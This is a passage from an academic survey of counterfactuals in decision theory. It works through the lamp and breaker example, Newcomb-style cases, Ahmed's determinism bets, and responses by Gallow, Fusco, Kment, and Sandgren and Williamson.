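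A Humean can say that the equations summarize what the laws imply for a circuit of this kind. The laws can rest on regularities in springs and currents elsewhere, so the untouched breaker need not display one itself. Maudlin can also treat the equations as a summary of what the laws imply, without the Humean account of laws. In a separate paper on causation, he argues that neither causes nor counterfactuals underpin the other, because natural law figures in the truth conditions of both. On his view, the state of the lamp's circuit and surroundings at noon, together with the laws, makes it true that the lamp would have lit. That explanation uses neither other worlds nor irreducible powers, but it works only if laws can govern what happens without anything further making them laws.

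## When does the ground of a counterfactual change what an agent should choose?

Someone deciding whether to press a switch doesn't need to know whether laws, powers or other worlds make it true that the lamp would light. Gibbard and Harper's formula for expected utility uses only the probability of each counterfactual and the value of each outcome. Suppose an agent would assign the same probability to each counterfactual and the same value to each outcome whether they accepted Lewis's theory or a theory of powers. Each act would then have the same expected utility on both theories, so switching theories would give the agent no reason to choose differently.

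Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Desirability* that what could have happened often affects how desirable the actual outcome is. For example, losing a gamble may be worse if a safe prize was available. But someone who feels this way cares whether the prize would have been theirs, not what makes that true. The only exception would be an agent who cared about powers or other worlds for their own sake.

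The ground of a counterfactual can still matter indirectly, by affecting the agent's probabilities. Two accounts of the ground may disagree about whether a counterfactual is true, or one may give it no truth value. They may also differ on which evidence is relevant to it.

### A switch, a breaker and a candle

Suppose, as before, that light adds 10 to the owner's utility and pressing the switch subtracts 1, but that the breaker now has a 0.3 chance of being faulty. The owner knows that the rest of the lamp works. The bulb, wiring and switch, taken without the breaker, are certainly disposed to light when someone presses the switch. An owner who considers only that disposition values pressing at 10 − 1 = 9. An owner who considers the whole circuit values pressing at 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6.

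Both figures are higher than 0, the value of doing nothing, so pressing the switch is better than doing nothing on either figure. Suppose the owner could light a candle instead, which is worth 7 after allowing for the effort. The switch is better on the first figure, and the candle is better on the second. The candle is the right choice, because an owner who pressed the switch in many situations like this one would get 6 on average. The smaller system does have a disposition to light, but the breaker also affects whether the owner gets any light.

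The choice of system also determines which evidence is worth having. If the owner could inspect the breaker first, they would press the switch if the breaker was sound and light the candle if it was faulty. That plan is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 7 = 8.4, which is 1.4 more than lighting the candle straight away. The inspection is therefore worth up to 1.4 to the owner, but someone who considered only the bulb, wiring and switch would see no value in it.

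Vetter's rule COUNT gives a third figure if both systems are relevant. Under COUNT, a counterfactual is true only if every relevant system has the corresponding disposition. When the breaker is faulty, the smaller system is disposed to light and the whole circuit is disposed to stay dark, so neither "the lamp would light" nor "the lamp would stay dark" is true. The probabilities of the two counterfactuals are then 0.7 and 0, and pressing has a utility of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. This omits the wasted effort of pressing when the breaker is faulty. An owner who relied on this figure would choose pressing over a candle worth 6.2, even though pressing is worth only 6.

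A dispositionalist can avoid these mistakes by using one large system that includes everything the agent thinks might affect the result. The agent doesn't have to work out in advance which objects would make a difference, because adding an idle object to a single system doesn't change whether the lamp would light. The agent still needs probabilities for the conditions the system might be in, as it would under any decision theory.

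### Should an agent care about causes?

In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Hedden (2023) argues that agents should rank acts by what would happen if they performed them, not by what the acts would cause. He thinks the two sometimes differ. A dispositionalist may be inclined to rank acts by their effects, since a thing that manifests a power usually brings something about, but Hedden's argument counts against doing so.

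One kind of case involves overdetermination. You want a window broken and don't care how it happens. Someone else has just thrown a rock that will break it if you do nothing. If you throw one too, your rock will knock theirs aside and break the window instead. Let the broken window be worth 10 and the effort of throwing −1. If you count only what your act causes, throwing is worth 9 and doing nothing is worth 0. But the window would break either way, so you would end up with 9 if you threw and 10 if you did nothing.

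In other cases, an act constitutes a good outcome instead of causing it. Suppose you would enjoy a walk before dinner for its own sake. Going for a walk doesn't cause you to go for a walk, so a theory that counts only effects seems to ignore the walk's value. Hedden's remaining cases involve determinism. He holds that if determinism is true, either the past or the laws counterfactually depend on the act, although the act can't cause either to be different.

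Gallow agrees that you shouldn't throw the rock, but denies that this is an objection to CDT. He distinguishes two causal relations. Token causation holds between particular events, such as your throw and the window's breaking. Causal influence holds when one matter makes a difference to another. If you throw, your throw causes the window to break, and you may have to pay for it. But whether you throw doesn't influence whether the window breaks, so the breaking isn't under your control. According to Gallow, the "causal" in "causal decision theory" refers to influence. He admits that Lewis and Brian Skyrms, another founder of the theory, occasionally wrote as if it referred to token causation.

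Lewis's formula already includes the value of the walk, because the walk is part of the outcomes that the formula evaluates. Gallow supposes that dinner will end with either cake or jello, each with a probability of 1/2, and that your choice doesn't affect which. A walk is worth 4 if followed by cake and 2 if followed by jello, while staying in is worth 2 with cake and 0 with jello. Going for the walk therefore has a utility of 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 2 = 3, and staying in has a utility of 1.

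Gallow also argues that Hedden and Lewis give the same advice in the deterministic case if they use the same counterfactuals. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, similarly attribute the problem in such cases to the standard way of assessing counterfactuals, not to CDT itself.

Gallow seems to be right about the formulas, since Hedden's preferred one is the same as Gibbard and Harper's. The founders of causal decision theory chose that name partly to leave room for different analyses of influence. Skyrms let each philosopher explain in their own way which factors lie outside an agent's influence, and James Joyce, who gave the theory one of its fullest statements, did much the same. A dispositionalist could therefore analyse influence in terms of powers and still be a causal decision theorist. But the analysis must compare what would happen under each option,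 because the fact that your rock exercises its power to break the window doesn't give you a reason to throw it.

Lewis and Joyce disagree about cases where no particular outcome would result from an act. Lewis assumed that each outcome would still have a specific chance. Joyce doubted this. He thinks that if you had one more child than you ever actually will, the actual facts don't determine what her chance of becoming a dentist would be. Hedden has similar doubts and suggests using imaging, as Joyce does, which redistributes the probability of each world over worlds where the agent performs the act. A theory of powers faces the same question, because it isn't obvious that the powers of actual things determine a chance for the imaginary daughter's career.

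### The Devil's game

A theory can give the right answers about everyday counterfactuals and still lead to bad choices when used in a decision theory. In *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, Elstein and Williams (2014) imagine that the Devil invites you to play a game. If you refuse, nothing changes. If you play, someone tosses a fair coin N times. You go to hell if every toss lands heads, and otherwise you get a sweet.

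Let refusing be worth 0, the sweet 1 and hell −h. The chance that every toss lands heads is 1/2ᴺ, so by the chances, playing is worth

(1 − 1/2ᴺ) − h/2ᴺ

You should refuse if h is greater than 2ᴺ − 1, so for any N, a bad enough hell makes playing a mistake. If hell has a value of −100, for example, the game is worth playing with seven tosses but not with six.

Now suppose you use the probabilities of counterfactuals instead. According to quantum mechanics, a dropped glass has a tiny chance of passing through the floor intact. Lewis still wanted "if you dropped the glass, it would break" to be true, so he treated worlds with such remarkable events, which he called quasi-miracles, as further away than worlds without them. A billion heads in a row is remarkable in the same way, so if you don't play, it is true that you would get the sweet if you played. If you are certain that you won't play,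 you will give hell a probability of zero, and you should play according to the formula, however terrible hell is. If you think there is a 10 per cent chance that you will play, you will give hell only a tenth of the weight it should have.

The theory can even lead you to choose the more dangerous of two games. In the original game, hell requires all heads. In the second, it requires one particular jumbled sequence of heads and tails, plus a further event that is almost certain. Hell is slightly less likely in the second game, but a jumbled sequence isn't remarkable, so Lewis's ranking doesn't count worlds where it occurs as more distant. The theory therefore favours the original game.

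Lewis's own decision theory avoids this result because it is based on what the chances would be. Elstein and Williams reply with a version in which the dangerous event is part of how you accept the Devil's offer. You nervously flip a huge number of coins as you say yes, and you go to hell if they all land heads. Lewis used the chances just after the act. By then the coins have landed, so the chance of hell is either 0 or 1, and in the closest worlds where you accept, it is 0.

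These examples depend on a particular treatment of remarkable events, as Elstein and Williams acknowledge, but they show at least that a decision theorist can't accept just any theory of counterfactuals. Vetter lets context exclude slight potentialities, which helps to make everyday counterfactuals true, but if the context excludes the coins' slight potentiality to land all heads, she has the same problem as Lewis. A theory like Jacobs's could instead say that you would get the sweet if you played only if every chain in which you play ends with the sweet. It would then be false both that you would get the sweet and that you would go to hell. Both probabilities would be zero, so playing would look exactly as good as refusing. A dispositionalist therefore needs to include the strengths of dispositions in the calculation, whatever "would" means in ordinary speech.

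### Supposition guided by chance

Elstein and Williams prefer to leave counterfactuals out of the basic theory. They start from two ways of supposing something. If we suppose that Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, the result would have been devastation. If we suppose that he did in fact press it, some safeguard must have worked, since we know that there was no nuclear war. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by supposing it in the first way, and evidential decision theory by supposing it in the second, as if it were new evidence.

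An agent can suppose things well or badly. On Elstein and Williams's view, the probability of B on the counterfactual supposition of A should equal the agent's expectation of the conditional chance:

Σ x · P(Ch(B | A) = x)

Here x ranges over the possible values of the chance of B given A. For the lamp, the formula assigns light a probability of about 0.7, so pressing is worth 6. In the Devil's game, it gives hell its full weight.

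Since chances change, the agent also has to use the chances as they are at the time of choice. Rhodri is locked in a tower, and his guards are alert. He could have drugged them yesterday evening, but he didn't. His chance of escaping today, given that he tries, is now low. Yesterday evening that chance was high, because he was most likely to try if he had drugged the guards first. If he relied on yesterday's chances now, he would climb out of the window and probably be caught.

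The same choice arises in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor makes the forecast, the chance that the opaque box will be empty is high given that the agent will take both boxes, and low given that the agent will take one. Those chances favour taking one box. Once the predictor has either filled the box or left it empty, its contents no longer depend on the choice, and the chances from then on favour taking both. Elstein and Williams say that an agent should decide using the chances just before the act. They allow earlier chances for other purposes, such as testing whether a companion really heard thunder. If she had heard it, you would probably have heard it too, but only because there would have been lightning a few seconds before.

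A plan to escape "some day next week" is harder to assess, because there is no single time whose chances we can use for every possible attempt. On Monday there is still a chance that Rhodri will drug the guards before a Friday attempt, and by Friday there is no chance of a Monday attempt. Elstein and Williams suggest considering each possible attempt separately, using the chances just before it. They leave open how to combine the results when some attempts are more promising than others.

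This approach explains good decisions without counterfactuals, but people still explain their choices by saying what would have happened. Perhaps the probability of a counterfactual equals the conditional chance. But a series of proofs, beginning with Lewis's, shows that no conditional with ordinary truth conditions can always satisfy an equation of this kind, given widely accepted assumptions. Elstein and Williams therefore treat counterfactuals as a way of expressing suppositions. One option is to deny that counterfactuals have truth conditions, as Edgington does. Another is to accept that speakers' probabilities for them are slightly wrong but good enough for communication.

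### When the conditional has no truth value

Cantwell (2012), in *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*, keeps conditionals but tries to separate decision theory from the metaphysics of possible worlds. He uses indicative conditionals about the future, such as "if I press the switch, the lamp will light". In his semantics, histories may share a past and then branch, and an indicative conditional concerns only the live histories, which are those the present leaves open. If no live history makes the antecedent true, the conditional has no truth value. The probability of a conditional is the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it has a truth value.

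Determinism can therefore change the advice. Suppose a predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and you think you are equally likely to take one box or both. The table shows evaluations of "if I take one box, I will get the million".

| What actually happens | Probability | If the choice is still open | If earlier events determine the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box is full and you take one | 0.495 | True | True |
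| The box is full and you take both | 0.005 | True | No truth value |
| The box is empty and you take one | 0.005 | False | False |
| The box is empty and you take both | 0.495 | False | No truth value |

If the choice is open, the conditional has a probability of 0.5, and so does "If I take both boxes, I will get the million as well as the thousand", so you should take both. If earlier events determine the choice, the first conditional has a probability of 0.495/0.5 = 0.99 and the second has a probability of 0.01, so you should take one box, as EDT also recommends.

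A conditional can lack a truth value without changing the advice. If earlier events determine whether the lamp's owner presses the switch, "if I press it, the lamp will light" has a truth value only when the owner will press it. But if pressing is no evidence about the breaker, the probability is still 0.7 and the utility is still 6. The advice changes only when the act is evidence about something it doesn't affect.

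Andy Egan's psychopath button is another such case. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure that he isn't a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press the button. With Cantwell's illustrative probabilities, "if Paul presses the button, he will get a good outcome" has a probability of about 0.82 if his choice is open, but only about 0.02 if earlier events determine it. Cantwell's theory can therefore recommend pressing if the choice is open, but not if it is determined.

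Cantwell takes this flexibility to be an advantage, since on one description of the case it respects Egan's intuition that Paul shouldn't press the button. A causal decision theorist will find it strange, because Paul either is or isn't a psychopath, and having an open choice gives him no more influence over that. Cantwell's semantics also still needs possibilities, in the form of histories. A dispositionalist could treat the live histories as the manifestation chains that can start from the present state of the world.

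### Is the material conditional enough?

The material conditional failed as an account of what would have happened if someone had pressed an untouched switch. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, argues that it is still adequate for someone who hasn't yet decided. He assumes that the agent considers every available act possible. An agent who believes "either I won't press the switch or the lamp will light" must then think that there is at least one possibility where they press it, and that the lamp lights in every such possibility.

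In Bonanno's example, Bob wants a hot shower in an Italian hotel. One tap is marked "c" and the other is unmarked. Bob thinks "c" stands for "cold", but it stands for "caldo", Italian for "hot". Before choosing, he believes that if he turns on the unmarked tap he will get hot water, and that if he turns on the marked one he will get cold. His belief in these material conditionals explains why it is rational for him to turn on the unmarked tap, even though he will get a cold shower.

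After Bob chooses the unmarked tap, he believes he won't turn on the marked one. He must then also believe the material conditional "if I turn on the marked tap, I will get hot water", simply because he thinks its antecedent is false. Bonanno therefore says that "if I were to turn on the marked tap, I would get cold water" restates what Bob believed before he chose. Whether the agent has already chosen matters for counterfactuals too. In Lewis's semantics, a counterfactual about an act you perform is true just when its consequent is true. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that an agent's probabilities for such counterfactuals therefore collapse into evidential probabilities once the agent updates on the act.

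In Bonanno's model, a function assigns an outcome to each combination of an act and an environment. For the lamp, it assigns light to a press with a sound breaker and darkness to a press with a faulty one. If the agent gives the faulty breaker a probability of 0.3, pressing is worth 6. The function already specifies what acts bring about, so the conditional doesn't have to. Bonanno shows that a decision theorist can manage with a simple conditional, but someone still has to explain what makes the function correct for acts that nobody performs.

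Bonanno also requires the agent to assign the same probabilities to the environment whichever act they suppose. This rules out believing that the opaque box will be empty if one takes both boxes and full if one takes only that box. To defend the requirement, Bonanno extends the story of Paul, who is now sure at first that he isn't a psychopath. A friend tells him about a study in which every psychopath was just as sure of not being one, while few other people were. Paul's confidence is now evidence that he is a psychopath, so he decides not to press the button. The friend then adds that every psychopath in the study pressed it. Paul's decision is therefore evidence that he isn't a psychopath, which seems to be a reason to press it after all. Bonanno concludes that people shouldn't treat their own beliefs or acts as evidence while deliberating.

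An evidential decision theorist can avoid this circle. EDT evaluates each option on the supposition that Paul takes it. If few people other than psychopaths press the button, pressing is strong evidence that it will kill him. Learning that he will refrain may reassure Paul that he isn't a psychopath, but it doesn't change what pressing would be evidence for.

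## If a choice was determined, what makes it true that another act would have had another result?

Suppose that the lamp's owner leaves the switch alone at noon, and that the distant past and deterministic laws together guaranteed this. If the owner had pressed the switch, either some event would have broken one of our laws of nature or the distant past would have been different. This hardly matters in everyday choices, where nobody cares whether one neuron fired abnormally or a few atoms in the early universe were displaced. It matters a great deal when an agent's payoff depends on the laws or on the distant past.

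### Four claims that conflict

In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow presents the problem as four plausible claims that can't all be true. They concern a choice you have just made in a deterministic world where nothing ever breaks a law.

1. If you had chosen differently, nothing would have broken a law.
2. If you had chosen differently, the universe would have had the same initial conditions.
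3. If you had chosen differently, something that is actually true would have been false.
4. If A □→ B and A □→ C are true, and B and C together necessitate D, then A □→ D is true.

The laws and the initial conditions together necessitate everything that actually happens, including your choice. If neither would have been different, then by the fourth claim nothing else would have been different either, which contradicts the third. (This assumes that "if A, B" and "if A, not B" can't both be true when A is possible.)

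Giving up the third claim would be drastic, because nothing would then depend on what you choose and every option would have the same expected utility. Lewis gave up the first and accepted a small miracle. Cian Dorr and Jeremy Goodman give up the second. On their view, if you had chosen differently, the past would have differed all the way back, if only in microscopic detail. Gallow finds it odd that our best physics would have been false if you had skipped a paragraph, and equally odd that the early universe would have been different.

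Both results also cause trouble for CDT. Suppose you are certain that nothing ever breaks a law, and someone offers you these bets:

| | Nothing breaks a law | Something breaks a law |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | $10 | $0 |
| Long shot | $1 | $11 |

You should obviously take the safe bet. But on Lewis's view, if you will in fact take the safe bet and win $10, then had you taken the long shot, a miracle would have occurred and you would have won $11. If you will in fact take the long shot and win $1, then had you taken the safe bet, a miracle would have occurred and you would have won nothing. The long shot is $1 better in both cases, so CDT recommends it. On Dorr's view, CDT avoids this mistake, but it still wrongly recommends the long shot if the bets are about initial conditions that you are certain of.

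### A bet on Christmas Day, 10 million BC

Gallow adapted these bets from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed describes a case where the agent doesn't know which column of the table she is in. Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P. She accepts Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1: raise hand | $10 | −$1 |
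| Bet 2: lower hand | $1 | −$10 |

P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the laws of the actual world determine that Suzie now lowers her hand. They determine this if she lowers it in every possible world where that state and those laws hold. "The laws of the actual world" means our laws, even when we ask whether P is true in some other world. So whether P is true in a world depends only on that world's state on that day.

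On Lewis's ranking, the closest worlds where Suzie raises her hand and the closest worlds where she lowers it all match the actual world on that day. P is therefore true in all of them or false in all of them. If p is her probability for P, the utilities under CDT are

U(raise) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(lower) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising her hand is $9 better whatever p is. But Suzie believes in determinism, so she knows that P is true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it. She is certain to lose $1 if she raises it and win $1 if she lowers it. Under EDT, these are the values of the two acts, so she should lower her hand. If she raised it instead, a bookmaker could repeat the offer and take another dollar each time.

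Ahmed also redescribes the bets. Among the worlds that matter to CDT, Suzie wins $10 by raising her hand only in those where something breaks one of our laws, so raising her hand has the payoffs of a bet against the laws of nature.

A causal decision theorist might reply that this is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and that taking both boxes is right there too. After losing her dollar, Suzie could even console herself as two-boxers do, by saying she would have lost $10 if she had lowered her hand. *Causal Decision Theory is false* answers partly with an informal poll. Everyone Ahmed asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred lowering the hand, and the causal decision theorists among them denied that their theory recommends anything else. The case also requires only an agent who believes in determinism, not a supernatural predictor.

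Another reply is that Suzie's act influences the distant past. Some philosophers hold that A causes B if the correlation between them would persist when a free agent controls A directly. On that theory, Suzie's act has an effect on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and under CDT she should lower her hand. Ahmed doubts that a theory with this consequence is about causation at all, but he doesn't object if those who accept it conclude that all our acts influence the distant past.

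Rejecting determinism doesn't entirely remove the problem either. Suppose that, under chancy laws, some past condition Q is 80 per cent likely to have held if Suzie lowers her hand, but only 20 per cent likely if she raises it. Raising pays $3 if Q held and −$1 if not, while lowering pays $1 if Q held and −$3 if not. CDT again favours raising, which pays $2 more whether or not Q held. But the evidential value of raising is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −$0.20, against $0.20 for lowering. This version is less damaging to CDT, because Suzie might win by raising her hand without anything breaking a law of nature. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can comfortably follow CDT here too.

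### Betting on the laws

In another of Ahmed's cases, as Williamson and Sandgren retell it, a scientist is almost certain that L, a system of deterministic laws, is true. The scientist has to end a paper by endorsing L or denying it, and cares only about being right. Endorsing L seems the obvious choice, but on Lewis's ranking, CDT always permits denying it.

To see why, suppose that endorsing L would be right. If the scientist does endorse it, L is true, and L and the past determined the endorsement. Denying L would have taken a miracle, so L would have been false and the denial would have been right. If the scientist denies L, the closest worlds where they endorse it obey L and share our past, so L and that past determine an endorsement. Since the scientist doesn't endorse L, L must be false, and the denial is right. Denying L would therefore be right whenever endorsing it would be, so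 denying it is at least as likely to be right, however strong the evidence for L.

Dorr and Goodman avoid this result because on their view the closest worlds keep our laws. But Williamson and Sandgren replace L with H, the proposition that the universe was once in a particular state, and suppose that the scientist has excellent evidence for H and is certain of determinism. The same argument then permits denying H, since the past would have been different if the scientist had acted differently. This case is further from real life, because evidence for an exact state of the universe is much harder to imagine having than evidence for a law. Williamson and Sandgren reply that a decision theory should never recommend an irrational act, even in far-fetched cases, and that Newcomb's problem is far-fetched too.

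### Elga's proof and Fusco's reply

Adam Elga turned the conflict into a proof, which Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out before replying to it. Let D be a deterministic theory you are confident of, and let H say that the past was in one of the states that, under D, lead to your raising your hand. You face two problems:

- In the law bet, raising your hand pays a prize if D is true, and not raising it pays the same prize if D is false.
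- In the Newcomb bet, you receive a large sum m if H is true, whatever you do, and a small extra sum t if you don't raise your hand.

A causal decision theorist would want to raise their hand in the law bet and leave it down in the Newcomb bet. The table gives the probability of each combination, supposing each act in turn.

| | D and H | D without H | H without D | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
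| Supposing you raise it | a | 0 | b | c |
| Supposing you don't | 0 | e | d | f |

The zeros mark impossible combinations. If D and H are both true, for example, you raise your hand. For raising it to be the better choice in the law bet, a must be greater than d + f. For leaving it down to be the better choice in the Newcomb bet, m(a + b) must be less than md + t. Since a causal decision theorist leaves it down however small t is compared with m, a + b can't be greater than d. But then a is no greater than d, which contradicts the requirement for the law bet.

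Lewis's and Dorr's views each fail half of this test. Lewis keeps the probability of H the same under both suppositions, which gives the desired answer in the Newcomb bet but not in the law bet. Dorr keeps the probability of D the same, which gives the desired answer in the law bet. But on Dorr's view, raising your hand makes H much more probable, so raising it is also the better choice in the Newcomb bet when t is small.

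Fusco replies that Elga's proof uses the same initial probabilities for both problems, whereas an agent's probabilities can change during deliberation. Learning what the prizes are can make you more confident that you will perform a certain act, and therefore more confident that a good predictor foresaw it. Fusco treats the laws as such a predictor. In Fusco's example, someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus, and is initially 75 per cent confident that a predictor foresaw her staying.

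In one problem, the predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if it foresaw her staying, or $15 in Secaucus if it foresaw her leaving. If she is 75% confident that the money is in Hoboken, staying is worth 0.75 × $10 = $7.50 and leaving is worth 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. As she leans towards staying, she becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken. In the other problem, a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it foresaw her staying, and there is $5 in Secaucus whatever it foresaw. Leaving is $5 better in either case, so she gets on the bus, and on the way she becomes more confident that the account is empty.

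A causal decision theorist starts both problems with the same probabilities, but her probabilities differ by the time she acts, and she makes different choices. Elga's proof shows that no single set of probabilities supports both of the choices she wants to make, but it doesn't rule out making both after starting from the same probabilities. If she faces both problems at once, the combined prizes create a third problem, in which staying is worth $22.50 and leaving $23.75. Neither option is better under every possible prediction, so CDT isn't committed to either in advance.

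Fusco's reply weakens the proof, but it doesn't help with Ahmed's examples if we keep Lewis's counterfactuals. Raising her hand is $9 better for Suzie whatever probability she gives P, so changing her mind about P doesn't change which act is better. Similarly, denying L is at least as likely to be right as endorsing it, whatever the scientist's probabilities are. A causal decision theorist who wants to avoid Ahmed's results has to change either the counterfactuals or how the theory uses them.

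### Which outcomes should count?

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, keep the counterfactuals but ignore some of them in deliberation. In their example, Simone can bet on a proposition about the past that she is 99 per cent confident is true. She wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She knows that if it is true, the past and the laws of nature determine that she won't bet. By the usual calculation, betting is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = $9,899.90. But she can't win the car unless a law of nature is broken, so the only outcomes the laws allow are that she bets and loses $10 or doesn't bet.

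They accept that Simone would win the car if the proposition were true and she bet, but they call this counterfactual irrelevant to her choice. Their "Selective Causal Decision Theory" has three steps:

1. For each act, find the outcomes that the act could bring about only if something broke a law, and set them aside.
2. Increase the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses about what the act would bring about, in proportion, so that they add up to 1.
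3. Calculate the act's expected utility from those hypotheses.

This makes betting worth −$10 to Simone. In Ahmed's case, Suzie sets aside winning $10 by raising her hand and losing $10 by lowering it, which leaves −$1 for raising and $1 for lowering. The theory agrees with CDT in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor could be wrong without anything breaking a law. It also doesn't change everyday decisions, because someone who believes in determinism knows that some outcomes would require a broken law but usually doesn't know which ones.

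James Joyce and Jordan Howard Sobel defend CDT by denying that Simone and Suzie face real decisions. For Joyce, someone whose hypotheses each settle what she will do is trying to find out what will happen, not choosing. Sandgren and Williamson object that this answer is too coarse. Suppose you have three options, A₁, A₂ and A₃, and each of three hypotheses rules out exactly one of them:

| | A₁ ruled out | A₂ ruled out | A₃ ruled out |
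|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A₂ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A₃ | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Two options remain open whichever hypothesis is true, so even Joyce should count this as a decision. But CDT recommends A₁ if you are confident enough that A₁ is ruled out, which is absurd. If you set aside the outcomes that would break a law, A₁ is worth 0, and A₂ and A₃ are each worth 10.

Sandgren and Williamson don't settle how sure an agent must be that an outcome would break a law before she sets that outcome aside. They consider requiring certainty, high confidence or knowledge. If certainty is required, Suzie should lower her hand when she is certain that P and her act are linked, but raise it when she is only 99 per cent sure.

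Kment objects in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that the same outcome can come about lawfully or unlawfully. Suppose you are certain of determinism, and let P be a proposition like Ahmed's, that yesterday's state and the actual laws determine that you won't raise your arm. Someone tossed a coin yesterday that had a 40 per cent chance of landing heads. You now choose between two free bets, each paying $1 if you win and nothing if you lose. If you raise your arm, you win if the coin landed heads or P is true. If you don't raise it, you win if the coin landed tails and P is true. You could lawfully win or lose either bet, depending on the coin, so the selective theory sets nothing aside. If p is the probability of P, the theory values raising your arm at 0.6p + 0.4 and not raising it at 0.6p. But raising your arm guarantees that P is false, so you would win only with heads, which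 has a 40 per cent chance. If you don't raise it, P is true and you win with tails, which has a 60 per cent chance. This seems a good objection, since the selective theory still counts the unlawful way of winning, in which you raise your arm and P is true.

### Holding fixed what the decision can't affect

Kment's own theory replaces the list of outcomes with a principle called Fixity. A fact is unaffected if it isn't causally downstream of your decision. Without backwards causation, the unaffected facts include the laws and the whole past. Under Fixity, if you are certain that something is an unaffected fact, you must stay certain of it when you suppose that you take any of your options. Suzie is certain that the laws link lowering her hand with P and raising it with not-P, and this link doesn't depend on her decision. So when she supposes that she raises her hand, she must also suppose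 that P is false. CDT violates Fixity by counting worlds where she raises her hand and P is true.

If determinism is true, only one option is compatible with all the unaffected facts. Kment's solution is to evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with them. In the cases Kment considers, this gives

U(A) = q × EV(A) + (1 − q) × CV(A)

where q is the probability that the unaffected facts settle whether you do A, given that they allow it. EV(A) is the value of A under EDT, assuming that they do settle it, and CV(A) is its value under CDT, assuming that they don't. The theory is thus a mixture of EDT and CDT, weighted by how likely it is that your choice was determined.

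In Newcomb's problem with a 99 per cent reliable predictor, someone who is certain of determinism should therefore take one box, as under EDT, and someone who is certain that the choice isn't determined should take both, as under CDT. The advice changes abruptly when an agent goes from thinking the past made one act 99.99 per cent likely to thinking it made the act certain. Kment replies that this reflects an abrupt change in how probable a full box is on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow the agent to take just one box.

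Besides this jump, causal decision theorists have to worry about Newcomb's problem. If you think you are equally likely to take one box or both, and nothing else changes, Kment's formula favours taking one box once your probability for determinism is above about 0.2 per cent. Few people could be that sure determinism is false. So the theory saves Suzie's dollar, but nearly everyone who follows it would take one box, and the original reason to prefer CDT was that it recommends taking both.

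Kment's theory can also recommend denying a law that you think is probably true. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that L is true and the past determines that you will deny it, a 10 per cent chance that L is true and the past determines that you will assert it, and a 30 per cent chance that L is false and your choice is open. You are then 70 per cent confident of L. But given that you can assert L, the probability that it is true is only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1/4, while given that you can deny L, the probability that it is false is 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3) = 1/3. So the theory recommends denying L. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, since the evidence for L is mostly evidence for a situation where you couldn't have asserted it. Ahmed's principle that you should bet on the more probable of two propositions you can't affect implies that you should assert L, but it also implies that people should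 take bets like Suzie's losing one, so it can't be right as it stands.

### Can both the laws and the past stay fixed?

Williamson and Sandgren change the counterfactuals instead. Following Daniel Nolan, they add impossible worlds to Lewis's ranking. In the closest world where the scientist denies L, the laws and the past are the same as ours, even though together they determine that the scientist endorses L. That world contains one local impossibility, and further impossibilities would make it less similar to ours. In this semantics, the scientist would be right to endorse L if and only if L is true, so CDT recommends endorsing L when it is probable. Elga's proof no longer applies, because combinations that it assigned zero probability can now have a positive probability.

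Williamson and Sandgren also offer a solution for readers who dislike impossible worlds. The scientist may be endorsing the claim that the actual world obeys L. In a world where a miracle leads the scientist to deny L, it is still true that our world obeys L, so the denial is wrong. If someone insists that the bet is about whatever world the agent ends up in, they reply that it isn't a proper decision problem, because the agent's act would change how outcomes depend on acts.

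But anything that keeps the laws and the past fixed also keeps P fixed, so Suzie goes back to raising her hand. The second solution even allows a bet on whether you actually take that bet. You lose $10 if you actually take it and win $100 if you don't. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of declining would value taking it at 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = $89, though anyone who takes it loses $10. Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine their new counterfactuals with the selective theory, because they need both to handle both of Ahmed's cases.

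Gallow keeps the first three of the four claims and rejects the fourth, which lets us combine the consequences of an antecedent. In Gallow's semantics, as in Pearl's, a counterfactual holds fixed whatever the antecedent doesn't influence. A counterfactual is true if some correct causal model makes it true. The variables in a correct model can't overlap, so every combination of their values must be possible. One correct model contains your choice and whether anything breaks a law, and in that model nothing would have broken a law if you had chosen differently. Another contains your choice and the initial conditions, and in that model the initial conditions would have been the same. No correct model contains all three variables, because the laws and the initial conditions together leave only one choice possible.

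With these counterfactuals, CDT recommends the safe bet both when the bets are about the laws and when they are about the initial conditions. But if the bets are on the conjunction that the initial conditions were c and nothing breaks a law, no correct model contains both your choice and the conjunction, so neither the semantics nor CDT gives an answer. Gallow doesn't count this against CDT, because it isn't clear whether the conjunction is outside your control. Two facts can each be outside your control even though their conjunction isn't. For example, if you don't toss a coin that you could have tossed, you couldn't have made it land heads, and you couldn't have made it land tails, but you could have made it land one way or the other.

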